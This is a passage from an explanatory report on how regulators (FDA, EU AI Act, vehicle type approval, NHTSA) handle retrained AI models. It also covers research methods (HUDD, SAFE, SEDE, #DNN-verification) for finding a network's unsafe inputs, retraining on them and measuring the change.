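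If a new version misses an acceptance criterion, the company must record the failure and keep that change off the market. The 2024 edition allows one exception: the company may rerun the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when, say, someone loaded a corrupted file. But it also lets the company judge its own failed test, so an inspector would want the record of every run as well as the final pass.

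The fourth component, update procedures, covers how the new software reaches hospitals, what users are told about it and how the company will monitor it for problems. Doctors used to an alarm may need to know that it now behaves differently, even if the change is an improvement. The FDA also asks whether the company has criteria for returning devices to the previous version.

### Departing from the plan

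A company deviates from its plan if it does not or cannot follow it, for example if it retrains on data that the protocol excluded or releases a model that missed its pass mark. Such a change will probably need a new application. If the company releases the change without one, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that breaks the rules on manufacture and labelling. The FDA can then seize the devices or ask a court to stop their sale. A company can choose not to make a planned change, or file an ordinary application for it instead.

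The company must carry out the plan within its quality system, the set of procedures and records that governs how it designs and makes its products. The FDA's new regulation for these systems took effect on 2 February 2026. As *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes, it incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, and adds some requirements of the FDA's own. The FDA considers the new requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar to the old ones, but the regulation no longer keeps a company's internal audit reports out of inspectors' routine reach. If an internal auditor found that test data had leaked into training, an FDA inspector can now ask for that report.

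### A real update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors decide whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, before they resort to invasive tests. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* describes the original version, which takes CT images of the lungs in slices no more than 3 mm thick. In a separate clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", the FDA stated that it had also reviewed and cleared the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)*, the plan lets the maker, IMVARIA, change the model's architecture, training data and types of input, provided performance remains non-inferior, meaning no worse than before by more than a set margin. As summarized there, the permission seems broad given that the FDA asks for specific changes, although the full plan may be narrower.

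The clearance involved no new clinical data. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of them IMVARIA staff, later compared version 2 with version 1 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). Version 2 adds a second network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the program falls back on version 1. The plan had set a margin of ten percentage points, so the team had to rule out a loss of that size in either sensitivity or specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly identifies as not having it.

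The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both also include zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement, though the plan did not require any. A ten-point margin is generous for a program that starts at 41%, because a loss of that size would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find.

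The published percentages show that the two versions disagreed on ten patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. The other two were regressions, where version 2 was wrong and version 1 had been right. Both were among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues consider most relevant to the program's intended use. In that group, version 2 found 23 of the 40 people with the disease, and version 1 found 22. The same 300 patients had been the test set for version 1's authorisation, so the comparison adds no evidence from new patients.

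None of this suggests that version 2 is unsafe. But a regulator told only that the update "passed under an authorised plan" would not know that it failed to show an improvement, or that it got two patients wrong whom the old version got right.

### How many devices have plans

Few companies have taken up the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 72% of those plans, the public record covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the plan for notifying users and the impact assessment. For the other dozen or so, it lacked even a brief account of at least one element.

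*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share, with plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, only 15 devices would have received plans in 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers probably drew their samples or identified plans differently. Even on the higher figure, five in six devices had no plan, so any retraining that significantly affects their safety needs a new application.

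Plans may become more common. In June 2026, FDA (2026) published a final order classifying a type of radiology software whose name includes "with predetermined change control plan". The agency's priorities for 2026 also include finishing another guidance document on such plans, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. It is less clear how they would work for generative AI. In *FDA Perspective*, a talk to the agency's advisers on digital mental health, Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific a list of changes could be for that technology.

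### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP Explained* (2026) notes that an AI medical device is high-risk if the EU's medical device rules require an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. Governments authorise these bodies, most of which are private. Before a high-risk device goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

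Under Article 43(4), the device needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining a lung-scan reader to diagnose a different disease would clearly qualify. It is harder to say whether retraining it to make fewer mistakes about the same disease would, because that depends on whether better accuracy "affects" compliance.

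Article 43(4) also has an exemption similar to the American plan. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider settled them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, the file that shows how the system meets the Act. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires that file to describe the changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail is enough. The FDA's plan is the most developed model available, so a company that already has one would have a good first draft, but no assurance that a European assessor would accept it.

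The exemption's wording is also a problem, because it covers systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale, and most medical AI does not. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation. If engineers retrain a locked model in-house and send out a replacement, it is debatable whether the system on sale has continued to learn. The company could still argue that it planned the retraining in the first assessment, which would put the change outside the definition in Article 3(23). The safest course is to describe the planned retraining in the file either way. The exemption also does not change the medical device rules, so the notified body may have to approve the same change under those.

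These provisions do not yet apply to medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* records. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives makers an incentive to leave a mediocre model unchanged, since doing so could postpone their duties under the Act.

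Article 43(4) does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are listed separately in section B of the Act's Annex I. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. For aircraft, those laws divide design changes into minor and major. A major change is one with an appreciable effect on airworthiness, and EASA must approve it before use. An approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself. Retraining a network that helps a pilot land would probably be a major change.

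### Type approval and software updates for cars

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval for cars. Before a car model goes on sale, a national authority or a test laboratory working for it checks examples of the model against each regulation that applies. The maker must then build every car to match the approved type. This worked well when cars left the factory in nearly their final form, but a maker can now replace a neural network in a million cars overnight.

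UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to cars. The authority first audits the procedures the carmaker uses to prepare, check and deliver updates (its software update management system) and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For every update, the carmaker must then determine which cars it is compatible with, whether it affects safety and whether it affects anything covered by a type approval, and keep records of this for the authority. The car must be protected against tampered updates, and if an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

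The regulation also uses identification numbers for software that matters to a type approval. When an update changes that software in a way relevant to the approval, the maker gives it a new number, which an inspector can read from the car. The number identifies the approved version in the car but doesn't measure how well the car's network recognises a sleepy driver.

If an update affects an approval, the maker must go back to the authority before release, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require new tests. Much therefore depends on the maker's own assessment of whether the approval is affected. For example, EU law requires new cars to have a drowsiness warning, so the drowsiness camera would be part of an approved system. Retraining changes only the weights, not the camera, its position or its alarm, so a maker could sincerely conclude that everything in the approval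 file is still true. The authority would then see the new error rates only if it asked for the records.

Newer UN rules on automated driving would require makers to keep supplying safety evidence after release. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote that June. Under the draft, the authority audits how the maker manages safety, examines its safety case and has the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads. Once the vehicles are in use, the maker must monitor them and report on their safety. These reports would let an authority compare a claimed improvement with what happened on the road, but only after the public had been using the new version.

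### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, without needing type approval from the government. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some vehicles and tests them. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets a maximum error rate for a camera that watches the driver. A carmaker can therefore retrain the neural network that processes the camera's images and send it to customers without showing NHTSA any test results.

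When a maker decides that its vehicles have a safety-related defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days. The report identifies the vehicles and describes the defect, the events that led the maker to find it, and the proposed remedy. The maker must also notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. This is legally a recall even when the remedy is a software download, as with Waymo's recalls of its driverless taxis.

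NHTSA does not have to approve the remedy before the maker releases it. The agency can ask for more information, investigate whether the remedy works and press for another recall if it doesn't. If a maker denies there is a defect, NHTSA can order a recall, but it must be ready to prove its case in court.

Whether a retraining appears in the public record therefore depends on what the maker calls it. If engineers find that the camera misses drivers in sunglasses and conclude that this is a defect, they have to file a report. If they regard the same retraining as a routine improvement, they may not have to. Makers must also send NHTSA copies of the defect notices they send to owners or dealers, which catches some of these cases, but not those where the maker sends no notice. Carmakers have reasons to call the retraining an improvement, since a recall brings bad publicity and possibly lawsuits.

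### What each authority can check

The table compares what an authority can examine before a retrained model reaches the public.

| Route | What the authority can check before release | What it cannot check by then |
|---|---|---|
| New FDA application | The new version's test results | Performance in everyday use |
| FDA change control plan | The methods, pass marks and planned changes | The new version's test results |
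| EU AI Act, substantial modification | The new version's documents and data | Performance in everyday use |
| EU AI Act, change planned in advance | The description of the change and its safeguards | The new version's test results |
| Vehicle type approval | The update process, and any update that the maker says affects an approval | Updates that the maker says do not |
| US vehicle law | Nothing, unless an investigation is already open | The retraining and its results |

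FDA reviewers normally read a company's results without running its model themselves. But under the AI Act, when a system needs an outside assessment, the notified body has access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and as a last resort it can ask for the trained model. That is probably the strongest verification power in any of these laws, but a planned change does not trigger a new assessment where the body could use it.

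After release, authorities depend heavily on records. FDA inspectors can examine a company's files, but the FDA doesn't intend to re-review changes the company made under its plan, even when the company summarises them in a later application for something else. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not a reportable event. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release.

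The imaginary drowsiness camera did worse on ordinary views after retraining. A plan like the FDA's would have required the maker to check performance that the retraining was not meant to change. If the plan set a pass mark for ordinary views and the new version missed it, the maker could not lawfully have released that version. Under type approval, the authority would have learned of the problem before release only if the maker had judged that retraining affected the approval. In the United States, NHTSA would probably have had to wait for complaints or crashes. Those might never have pointed to the camera, because a driver who falls asleep and hits a tree is unlikely to know that an alarm should have sounded.

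## How are observed errors used to find unsafe inputs and retrain the model?

Before retraining a camera, engineers have to decide what to retrain it on. Looking through all 506 of the drowsiness network's failures for common features is slow, and engineers can easily miss a cause that shows up in only ten of them. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg worked with IEE on three methods that automate parts of the job, called HUDD, SAFE and SEDE. SAFE and SEDE build on HUDD.

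### Grouping the failures

HUDD stands for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks). Fahmy and colleagues reasoned that if a network gets two images wrong for the same reason, the same parts of the network should be responsible for both errors. HUDD therefore calculates how much each neuron (one of the network's small units) contributed to the wrong answer for each image.

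It does this with an existing technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The network processes the image in the normal way while the program records how active each neuron is. The program then works backwards. It takes the score of the answer the network chose and divides it among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It divides each of those shares among the neurons one layer further back, and so on. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10 and receives input from two others, one of which contributes three times as much as the other. Those two get 7.5 and 2.5. In general,

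R(i) = Σ [z(i, k) ÷ total z into k] × R(k), summed over every neuron k in the next layer

where R is relevance and z(i, k) is what neuron i contributed to neuron k.

The resulting grid of numbers for one layer is a heatmap. A heatmap of the input layer can be laid over the image. For one image of an eye, it highlights the pupil and part of the eyelid. HUDD uses heatmaps of the inner layers because these tend to leave out irrelevant details such as the background. These heatmaps are large. For one inner layer of AlexNet, the design that most of the tested networks follow, the heatmap has 169 × 256 = 43,264 numbers per image.

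To compare two failing images, a and b, HUDD rescales their heatmaps to a common range and calculates the distance between them:

distance(a, b) = √ Σ (H_a − H_b)², summed over every entry in the heatmap

HUDD then groups the images by hierarchical clustering. Each image starts as its own cluster, and HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which adding more barely makes them tighter. It repeats the clustering for every layer and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

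The drowsiness network's 506 failures fell into 14 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each has to study 70 images, or 14% of the failures, to work out what each cluster has in common. Retraining doesn't depend on this inspection, but the safety analysis does, and the engineer can discover from it that retraining is the wrong remedy. For example, IEE's gaze network sorts a driver's gaze direction into eight categories. In some of its clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the line between two categories. But one cluster held eyes looking straight ahead, and more training images can't fix those errors because none of the eight categories covers that direction.

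Fahmy and colleagues also checked whether the clusters corresponded to real causes of error. A simulator had generated the images for several of the networks, so the team knew the exact head angle and eye opening in each image. They listed the values at which they expected errors, such as a head turned fully to one side, and counted the clusters whose images were concentrated near one of those values. The count was 15 of 17 clusters for the network that classifies head position, 13 of 15 for the gaze network, and only 8 of 14 for the drowsiness network.

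The clusters that didn't match anything on the list may be more interesting. Some of the drowsiness clusters showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, and two of the head-position clusters showed visible white teeth, which the training images lacked. The simulator had no setting for eye shape, so a team that searched only its settings would not have discovered that the camera did worse for people with such eyes.

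### Choosing new images and retraining

The engineers next gather a large pool of new images, from the road or from a simulator. Labelling real photographs is expensive, so HUDD picks out a small number that seem likely to cause errors. It makes a heatmap for each new image and assigns the image to the cluster containing the failing test image nearest to it. Every image is nearest to something, including those the network handles perfectly well. HUDD therefore limits how many images each cluster can take, and fills the places with the closest images first:

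places for cluster i = (test set size × s) × (1 − test accuracy) × (failures in cluster i ÷ all failures)

Here s is a fraction between 0 and 1 that reflects how much labelling the team can afford. Fahmy and colleagues set it to 0.3. The drowsiness network had 4,232 test images and an accuracy of 88.03%, so a cluster with 80 of the 506 failures would get

4,232 × 0.3 × 0.1197 × (80 ÷ 506) ≈ 24 places

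The test set size multiplied by the error rate is the number of failures, which cancels out of the formula, so each cluster gets 0.3 times its own number of failures. For the whole drowsiness network, this comes to about 152 images. The experiment used 160, probably because the program rounded up in each cluster. People would have had to label those 160 images instead of all 4,103 in the pool. The formula assumes that the new images cause errors as often as the test images did, and for the same reasons in the same proportions.

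HUDD then balances the clusters by duplicating images at random until every cluster has as many as the largest. This turned the 160 drowsiness images into 336, or 24 per cluster. A rare cause with five new images then has as much influence on training as a common one with 24. But the network still trains on only five different images of the rare cause, each repeated about five times.

Finally, training resumes from the network's existing weights, using the 336 images together with all 1,704 original training images. Fahmy and colleagues keep the old data so that the network does not lose accuracy on the kinds of inputs where testing found no errors. If it trained only on images of half-hidden eyes, it could improve on those while getting much worse on ordinary faces. The old images make this less likely but can't rule it out, because they include only some of the ordinary faces the network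 could encounter. The imaginary camera that got worse on ordinary views could have been retrained this way.

### How much six networks improved

Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks. They used simulated images for gaze, drowsiness, head position and facial landmarks (27 points on a face), and real photographs for traffic signs and for detecting whether a person wears glasses. They compared HUDD with two simpler methods that had the same labelling budget. Both methods labelled randomly chosen new images, but one trained the network on all of them and the other only on those the network got wrong. Both duplicated images until they had as many as HUDD. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

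| Network | Failing test images | Clusters | Accuracy before | After, better simple method | After, HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Drowsiness | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
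| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD improved every network and beat the better simple method each time, but only by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from adding data and training further, regardless of how the team chose the images. The head-position network gained 24.1 points with HUDD and 22.7 with the better simple method, so about 94% of its gain did not depend on HUDD. For drowsiness, the share was about two-thirds. HUDD's advantage also varied between runs. For landmarks and glasses, a network retrained with HUDD beat one retrained on random images in only about 60% of pairings.

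The gaze network was the exception, as both simple methods made it slightly worse while HUDD made it slightly better. On 132,630 test images, HUDD removed about 370 errors and the random method added about 200. Carelessly chosen new images can evidently make an already good network worse.

The gains in the head-position experiment are harder to interpret because the network got few of the new images wrong. It had failed on 56% of its test images, but the method that kept only errors found an average of about 13 among 481 new images. HUDD's assumption that new images fail as often as test images was therefore wrong by a factor of about 20. The errors-only method copied each of those images more than fifty times, and accuracy still rose by 22.7 points.

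Thirteen pictures seem too few to explain such a large improvement. The networks had made only 10 to 13 passes through their training data, so some of them might have improved just by training for longer. Fahmy and colleagues did not include a network that trained longer on the old images alone, so their results can't separate the effect of new data from the effect of more training. A manufacturer could easily run that comparison. Without it, the manufacturer may credit the new images of turned heads with an improvement that came from longer training.

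### Clustering without access to the network

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, and engineers have to write code that calculates relevance for each type of layer. A carmaker that buys its network from a supplier may not have that access. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method called SAFE, which groups failures by what the images look like.

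SAFE passes each failing image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. SAFE then takes 512 numbers that VGG-16 calculates about the image and compresses them to 256 by removing redundant information. It groups the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. An image with enough neighbours within a set distance is a core point. Core points that lie close together form a cluster with their neighbours, and the cluster can have any shape. DBSCAN treats images in sparse regions as noise and assigns them to no cluster.

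Noise matters for safety because a rare cause of failure can end up there. In one example, ten failing images show an eye in an unusual position. They form a cluster only if the algorithm requires ten neighbours or fewer; otherwise they disappear from the analysis. Attaoui and colleagues think the requirement is unlikely to exceed ten in practice, but a safety engineer would still be wise to check the noise as well as the clusters.

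SAFE uses HUDD's formula to set how many new images to select, then takes those closest to the core points. After retraining, accuracy was 96.74% for gaze, 96.29% for drowsiness, 69.58% for head position, 79.17% for landmarks, 93.47% for traffic signs and 97.14% for glasses. SAFE was more accurate than HUDD on all six, by margins ranging from 0.1 percentage points for glasses, which could easily be chance, to 3.9 for landmarks. SAFE's slowest step took at most three and a half minutes, compared with up to 65 for HUDD, and for the gaze network it needed 74 megabytes of memory, compared with about 79 gigabytes for HUDD.

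Clusters can be useful for retraining even when they explain little about the errors. For the glasses network, SAFE typically sorted roughly 820 failures into two clusters, which is too few to tell a safety engineer much. Yet retraining on images chosen from those clusters gave the highest accuracy of any method.

For the networks with simulated images, SAFE's clusters covered more of the values at which the researchers expected problems than HUDD's did: 92% versus 71% for gaze, 64% versus 50% for drowsiness, and 80% versus 60% for head position. But in the head-position example that Attaoui and colleagues describe in detail, both methods missed faces tipped so far down that part of the face was hidden, as may happen when a driver falls asleep.

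Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people can tell what the images in a cluster have in common. They showed 19 doctoral students 5, 10 or 15 images from a cluster, and 89% of answers were correct with five images and 74% with fifteen. The difference could be chance, but looking at more images clearly did not help much. However, the students chose from a list of possible causes, which an engineer facing a new kind of failure would not have.

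### Which way of clustering works best?

HUDD and SAFE each combine several techniques, most of which their developers chose by following common practice. In a later study, Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 combinations of methods for describing the images, compressing the descriptions and clustering the results. They used six networks, including ones that predict steering angles and detect unattended children in cars.

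Clusters are hard to judge because nobody knows for certain why a network failed. The researchers therefore caused failures themselves. They altered images that a network had classified correctly, for example by darkening them, until the network got them wrong. They could then measure a cluster's purity, which is the share of its images that failed for the cluster's most common cause. A cluster of 20 images, 18 of them darkened, has a purity of 90%.

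The best combination described images with a pre-trained network, as SAFE does, and clustered them with DBSCAN, but compressed the descriptions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar images close together. The best combinations reached an average purity of 94.3% and found 96.7% of the causes. They also worked when a cause accounted for fewer than 10% of the failures, which is encouraging because rare causes are the ones people overlook.

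Real failures are probably harder to sort, because every artificially darkened picture is dark in the same way, while a real failure might combine a turned head, a shadow and an unusual face. The study also measured the quality of the clusters but did not retrain any networks on them. Given the glasses network's two clusters, purer clusters may not lead to better retraining.

### Turning clusters into readable rules

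A cluster is only a set of images, and two engineers might describe it differently. SEDE replaces their descriptions with explicit conditions. It starts with HUDD's clusters of real photographs and uses a simulator that generates faces from adjustable settings, such as head angle and lighting direction. Fahmy and colleagues used two simulators, one with 13 settings and a more realistic one with 23.

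For each cluster, SEDE runs three searches. Each search works on a population of 25 simulated images, repeatedly altering and recombining their settings and keeping the images that best meet its goal. The first looks for varied images whose heatmaps resemble those in the cluster. For each of these images, the second looks for a similar one that makes the network fail. For each failing image, the third looks for the most similar image that the network gets right, so that SEDE has examples from both sides of the boundary between failure and success.

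A rule-learning algorithm called PART uses these examples to find settings that separate failing images from successful ones. In one example, its rules predict that the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees and succeeds if it is turned less than 13.34 degrees. Between those angles, they predict failure only if the head is also tilted by more than 60 degrees. PART leaves out any setting that failing and successful images share. If all the images show a face looking up, the rules will not include that condition and would seem to apply to faces looking down as well. SEDE therefore adds the range of each missing setting to the rule.

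Such a rule is much more useful to a safety engineer than a folder of pictures. The engineer can estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far, or have the car warn them that monitoring is unavailable when they do. A regulator can also read the rule and ask why the limit is 50 degrees.

To check the rules, the team generated 500 simulated images matching each rule. One head-position network got 87.0% of random simulated images right, but only between 6.2% and 79.8% of those inside the regions the rules marked as unsafe. It was therefore much less accurate than average in some of these regions and only slightly less accurate in others. Across three networks, accuracy was significantly lower inside 25 of the 26 regions. The team checked the rules only on simulated faces, so the results don't show that real drivers' head positions become hard to judge at 50.34 degrees.

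SEDE could describe 26 of the 31 clusters. For one of the others, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. The three searches were slow, taking around 80 hours per cluster with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more realistic one.

For retraining, SEDE generates new images that match the rules. The simulator provides the correct answer for each, so nobody has to label them. The team used 50 images per cluster and tested the retrained networks on real photographs.

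| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD's selection | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
| Head position, simpler simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head position, realistic simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

The choice of images made a big difference here. SEDE beat the next best method by 6 to 10 points, and on two of the three networks the other methods lowered accuracy. Fahmy and colleagues think this happened because the simpler simulator rarely produced dangerous conditions by chance, so the retraining set contained too many easy cases.

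They also point out that they may have discarded useful old images. To stop simulated faces from outweighing real ones, they kept every real photograph but only 5% of the old simulated images. For the first head-position network, this cut the training set from 21,976 images to about 1,900. In HUDD's original experiment, all the old data stayed in the training sets, and random images usually helped. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that a manufacturer should record what it removed from the training set as carefully as what it added.

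The evidence for head position is weak, however, because the photographs came from two people, one for training and one for testing. An improvement of 18.65 percentage points on 500 test images means the network got about 93 more pictures of one person right.

### Better tools since then

All these experiments used old networks (AlexNet dates from 2012 and VGG-16 from 2014). A team starting today could describe its failing images with much stronger pre-trained models. It could also use a model trained on both pictures and text to suggest a description of each cluster, which might replace some of SEDE's slow searching. It could use AI to generate pictures of missing conditions, as Hawkins's 2025 stop-sign example did for rain and glare. People would still have to check the descriptions and pictures for errors.

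### Using one test set for two purposes

HUDD clusters the errors a model makes on the test set, uses the clusters to choose new training images, and then measures the improvement on the same test set. It never trains on the test images themselves, which would be worse, but it does train on images chosen because they resemble the ones the model got wrong. The measured improvement probably overstates how much better the model has become on other images.

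Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE leaves out new images on which the model fails for reasons not seen in the test set. They explain that such images would not raise accuracy on the test set, which they assume represents the real world. But for a safety engineer, those are some of the most valuable images in the pool, because they reveal hazards that nobody knew about, which ISO 21448 puts in area 3.

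The double use of the test set also makes the comparison between methods unfair, because HUDD and SAFE used the test errors to choose their images and the simple methods did not. HUDD's lead of 0.3 to 2.1 points is small enough that a fresh test set might substantially reduce or even remove it. The much larger gains over the original networks are more believable, because random selection achieved most of them without using the test errors. But even these gains may not hold for other people, since all the test images for head position and landmarks in HUDD's experiment came from a single simulated face.

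SEDE retrains a network three times and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the test set, so the choice depends on chance as well as quality. If the three versions were equally good but their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about 1.7 points too high on average. The team treated HUDD and the random method in the same way, so the comparison between methods is fair in this respect. But the selection tends to inflate the gain over the original network, which was only 4.5 points for the first head-position network.

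The remedy is to divide the test images before anyone looks at the errors. One part guides the retraining, and the other stays unseen until the new version is finished. Ideally the two parts would show different people. Dividing the images leaves fewer failures to cluster. If the drowsiness team had set aside half of its 506 failures, a cause with ten examples would have been left with about five, and DBSCAN might have classified those as noise. The better solution, though the most expensive, is to have people outside the development team assemble a new test set, as in Hawkins's example.

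### Accuracy is not safety

Even on a perfect test set, accuracy wouldn't reflect how severe each error is. The drowsiness network's accuracy rose from 88.03% to 94.41% with HUDD, so its errors fell from 506 to about 237. Both totals combine false alarms with cases where the network missed closed eyes. Suppose the old network missed closed eyes 100 times and raised 406 false alarms, while the new one missed them 200 times and raised 37 false alarms. Accuracy would rise by the same amount, even though the network missed closed eyes twice as often. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published accuracy figures can't rule it out.

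The gaze network has a similar problem. Some of its errors occurred when the eyes were looking almost exactly along the line between two categories, such as "top centre" and "top right". Mistaking one for the other will rarely matter, since the driver is looking away from the road in nearly the same direction. An error on a driver whose pupils are barely visible could matter a lot. If all errors count equally, a retraining that fixed 500 borderline cases and broke 100 serious ones would be recorded as an improvement of 400.

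HUDD balances the clusters so that rare causes have as much weight in training as common ones, but it reports an average that a cause with ten test images barely affects. It also reports only the net change, which hides any regressions.

SEDE's rules describe 26 dangerous regions, and its simulators can generate any number of new images from each. Fahmy and colleagues used such images to measure how poorly the original networks performed in each region, including the one where accuracy was only 6.2%. Repeating this test on the retrained networks would have been more informative, and the researchers already had the tools to do it. It would have shown which regions had become safer.

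## Can the unsafe input space be measured before and after retraining?

To show that a region of the input space has become safer, a team needs to measure its safety the same way in the old and new versions of the system. Researchers have tried to do this by mathematical proof, by testing within ranges of conditions such as head angle and lighting, and by dividing the whole input space into small cells.

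### Counting the inputs that break a rule

Formal verification proves how a network behaves on every input in a region, rather than testing a sample of them. The team writes a safety property, which gives a range for each input variable and a rule the output must obey throughout those ranges. A program called a verifier then either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

That answer is of little use for comparing versions. If the old network breaks the rule on a million inputs and the new one on ten, the verifier reports a violation for both. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore defined a counting version of the task (# is the usual sign for a counting problem). Its result is the violation rate:

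violation rate = inputs in the region that break the rule ÷ all inputs in the region

In the smallest example, a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, and its output should never be negative. With the inputs rounded to two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs. The output is negative for 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

To get an exact count, a program runs the verifier repeatedly. If no input in the region breaks the rule, the region's violation rate is zero. If every input does, the rate is 100%. Otherwise, the program cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the pieces where every input breaks the rule.

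The number of pieces grows very fast as the network gets more inputs, and a shortcut is unlikely. Even finding one violation is NP-complete, which means nobody knows how to do it quickly in every case. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. The proof turns any such puzzle into a network in which each violating input matches exactly one solution, so a fast way to count violations would also count the solutions.

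### Bounds instead of an exact count

Their alternative, CountingProVe, counts only a small piece of the region and scales up. It collects a sample of violating inputs, cuts the region so that half of the sample lies on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. The estimate is

2^(number of cuts) × violation rate in the piece × piece's share of the region × 0.986

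For example, after ten cuts the piece might take up 1/500 of the region and have a violation rate of 2%. The estimate would be 1,024 × 2% × 1/500 × 0.986, or about 4.0%.

A single estimate may be far off, because the cuts rarely split the violations evenly. But a fair coin toss chooses the side, so the estimates average 0.986 times the true rate however uneven the cuts are. One run therefore overshoots the true rate with probability at most 0.986, and the chance that 350 independent runs all overshoot is at most 0.986^350, or about 0.8%. The lowest of 350 estimates is therefore a lower bound with at least 99% confidence. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the true rate.

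The test networks in the table have two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. The experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Time for exact count | Bounds on the rate | Time for bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test network | 2 | 20.78% | 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
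| Test network | 5 | None | Stopped at 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 minutes |
| Test network | 10 | None | Stopped at 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | None | Stopped at 24 hours | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | None | Stopped at 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |

These bounds are tight enough to confirm a drop from 50% to 10%, but too wide to confirm an improvement in a network that already works fairly well. Marzari and colleagues list results for five ACAS Xu networks, and all five intervals overlap, so they don't show which network breaks the rule least often. If retraining had turned network 2.7 into network 2.1, nobody could show from these figures that it had helped.

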